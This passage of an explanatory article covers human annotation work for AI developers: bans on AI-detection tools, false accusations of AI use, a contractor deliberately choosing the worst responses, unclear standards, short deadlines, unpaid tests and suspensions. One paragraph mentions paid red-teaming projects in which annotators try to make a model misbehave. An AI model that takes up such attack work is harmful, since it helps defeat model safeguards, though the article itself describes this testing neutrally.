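The internal instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI-detection tool, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. This rule is reasonable, since GPTZero recognized only six of ten ChatGPT-written summaries when Veselovsky and colleagues tested it in 2023. Later detectors have also done poorly in realistic conditions.

Reviewers may not use AI either, even to correct grammar or translate. When they suspect someone of using it, they must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Possible clues include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work.

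Speed is a doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected AI users in *A Penny for Your Prompts* took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that AI users finish sooner. Very fast work is better evidence of carelessness, whether or not the worker used AI.

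Human readers make mistakes too. In the same survey, a fifth of the participants the two raters suspected of using AI had neither admitted it nor done the copying and pasting that the researchers treated as evidence of it. The raters also cleared 11 people who had done at least one of these. The researchers didn't know who had really used AI, so they couldn't tell which method was wrong in each case. The apparent false accusations were mostly on Prolific, where people generally wrote better answers.

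Even a low rate of false accusations can affect many people in a large project. Suppose 8% of 10,000 annotators use AI, and reviewers identify 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 3% of the others. They would identify 640 people who used AI and wrongly suspect 276 who didn't, so about 30% of the suspects would be innocent. If 40% of the annotators used AI, only about 5% of the suspects would be innocent.

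Looking for a pattern across an annotator's texts reduces these mistakes if they are random. If a reviewer wrongly suspects one honest text in ten, and acts only when at least three of an annotator's five texts look suspicious, fewer than 1% of honest annotators will face action. But a person's style carries over from one text to the next, so someone who writes formally and likes dashes may look suspicious all five times. Research cited in the survey paper suggests that people have started using words that chatbots favour, which will make honest texts harder to tell from chatbot output.

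The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions to annotators, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. This is a reasonable way to catch cheats, but an honest annotator can't answer an accusation without knowing the evidence behind it. One contractor who admitted using AI shared a termination letter that referred only to the "authenticity" of the work.

Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it immediately removes experts when it has "confirmed" that they used AI, and that it invests heavily in systems to detect misuse. Its statement doesn't specify what counts as confirmation. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Mercor required at least one annotator to install monitoring software. Such software might provide better evidence than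 writing style, but it considerably reduces annotators' privacy.

Academic researchers reacted less uniformly. Of the 44 who saw AI-written answers, 17 blocked the workers, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against any worker. Six left the answers in their data without marking them. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that punishing workers based on unreliable signals raises ethical problems and can lead researchers to discard valid data.

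Preventing AI use avoids having to accuse annotators of it, but the evidence that prevention works is mixed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI and by four of the 50 who weren't asked, a difference that could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell from 84% to an estimated minimum of 27% when the researchers disabled copying and pasting, but 29% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The restriction seems to have replaced some fluent AI text with careless human text.

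### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing responses at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. People who design quality controls usually assume that bad ratings come from carelessness, confusion or lack of skill rather than sabotage.

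They were probably right about large projects, but the effect would be noticeable in a small one. Suppose each of the 20 annotators in the invented batch normally gets 5% of comparisons wrong. If one of them chooses at random instead, the batch's error rate rises to about 7.3%, or to about 9.8% if that person always picks the worse response.

Gold questions will reveal an annotator who always picks the worse response, but repeated items won't. Someone who chooses at random half the time and picks the worse response the other half will get a quarter of two-choice gold questions right on average, and has less than a 2% chance of getting at least four out of five. A project with no gold questions and only one label per item will catch this person only if a reviewer happens to read their work.

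### Unclear standards and short deadlines

Honest annotators can also produce bad labels when a project's rules make careful work difficult. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* that September. The report combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Because a union and an advocacy group recruited the participants through social media and worker networks, the survey's percentages describe those who responded and may overstate how common these problems are among all annotators.

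Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. According to the report, 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but this includes people who said it happened about once a month. It happened at least several times a week for 46%.

One worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, said that workers had to be 97% accurate under instructions that didn't cover many of the responses they had to rate. Someone who is right 95% of the time would miss that target on about three out of four checks of 100 items. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

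Many companies also set an average time for each task. More than half of the respondents with such a target said it was often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and a third did so frequently every week. Unless someone else completes these tasks, the dataset will lose its longest and most complicated items, and an audit of the finished work won't show that they are missing.

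*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One said that the time allowed per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. The task was to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If a task has two responses and reading them takes four minutes, the time left for fact-checking and rating drops from 26 minutes to 11.

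Another worker said that when two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and in practice the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their ratings. Casilli, a sociologist, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such decisions. Agreement measured after these meetings will be close to perfect whether or not the ratings are right. Recording both original answers would preserve the disagreement and show whether the same person always gives way.

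In December 2024, Google told contractors that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. An annotator who doesn't know the safe dose of paracetamol could still rate a response's tone. That rating is useful if the developer keeps the note with it, but misleading if a model is later trained on it as a rating of the whole response.

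Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. If so, bad ratings would mainly distort Google's view of its models' quality, not their training. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

### Unpaid work, suspensions and appeals

In the union survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. Unpaid tests and training favour people who can afford to work for nothing, as qualification labour on Mechanical Turk does. The rest may drop out before a developer sees any of their judgments.

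Direct evidence that companies make annotators redo rejected work without pay is hard to find. In the closest cases, workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that companies rejected work without explaining why, which left them unable to improve. A former Outlier worker also said that some tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished lost the whole hour's pay.

The same worker described projects in which annotators had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Paying only for success gives annotators a strong reason to choose easy attacks or exaggerate minor faults. The developer may also have no record of the attacks the model resisted, which it would need to estimate how often attacks succeed.

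Losing access altogether is more serious. The survey found that 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid while suspended. It doesn't show how many of the suspensions were justified. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months for allegedly violating community guidelines and received what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager who knew the worker eventually had the suspension lifted. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason, which is plausible, but the reversal alone doesn't prove it.

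Appeals against individual ratings can be just as ineffective. An Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked down their work. Managers often advised people in this position to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead of appealing. If one wrong verdict in ten tasks has pulled a worker's score down to 90%, the worker needs ten more perfect tasks to reach 95%. Meanwhile, the disputed label may stay wrong in the dataset.

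Annotators also lose work for reasons unrelated to quality. Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor worker in the article by 科技迷M, joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. When Mercor offered her another job, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep because she feared losing that one too. Such insecurity could easily lower the quality of her ratings, though the article contains no measurements of this.

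*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, describes US lawsuits accusing Scale AI of failing to pay workers and misclassifying employees as contractors. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said that its pay bands are clear and its rates match or exceed local minimum wages. Tech Policy Press reports that Appen, another labelling company, said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. In these replies, neither company said how many exclusions it later finds to be mistakes.

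A company could use its own records to estimate what share of its exclusions were mistaken, by having a second reviewer examine a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. If the second reviewer overturned 20 of 200, then probably about 6% to 15% of all the exclusions were mistaken by that reviewer's standard. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute because it misses everyone who gave up after an automated reply and didn't know a manager who could help.
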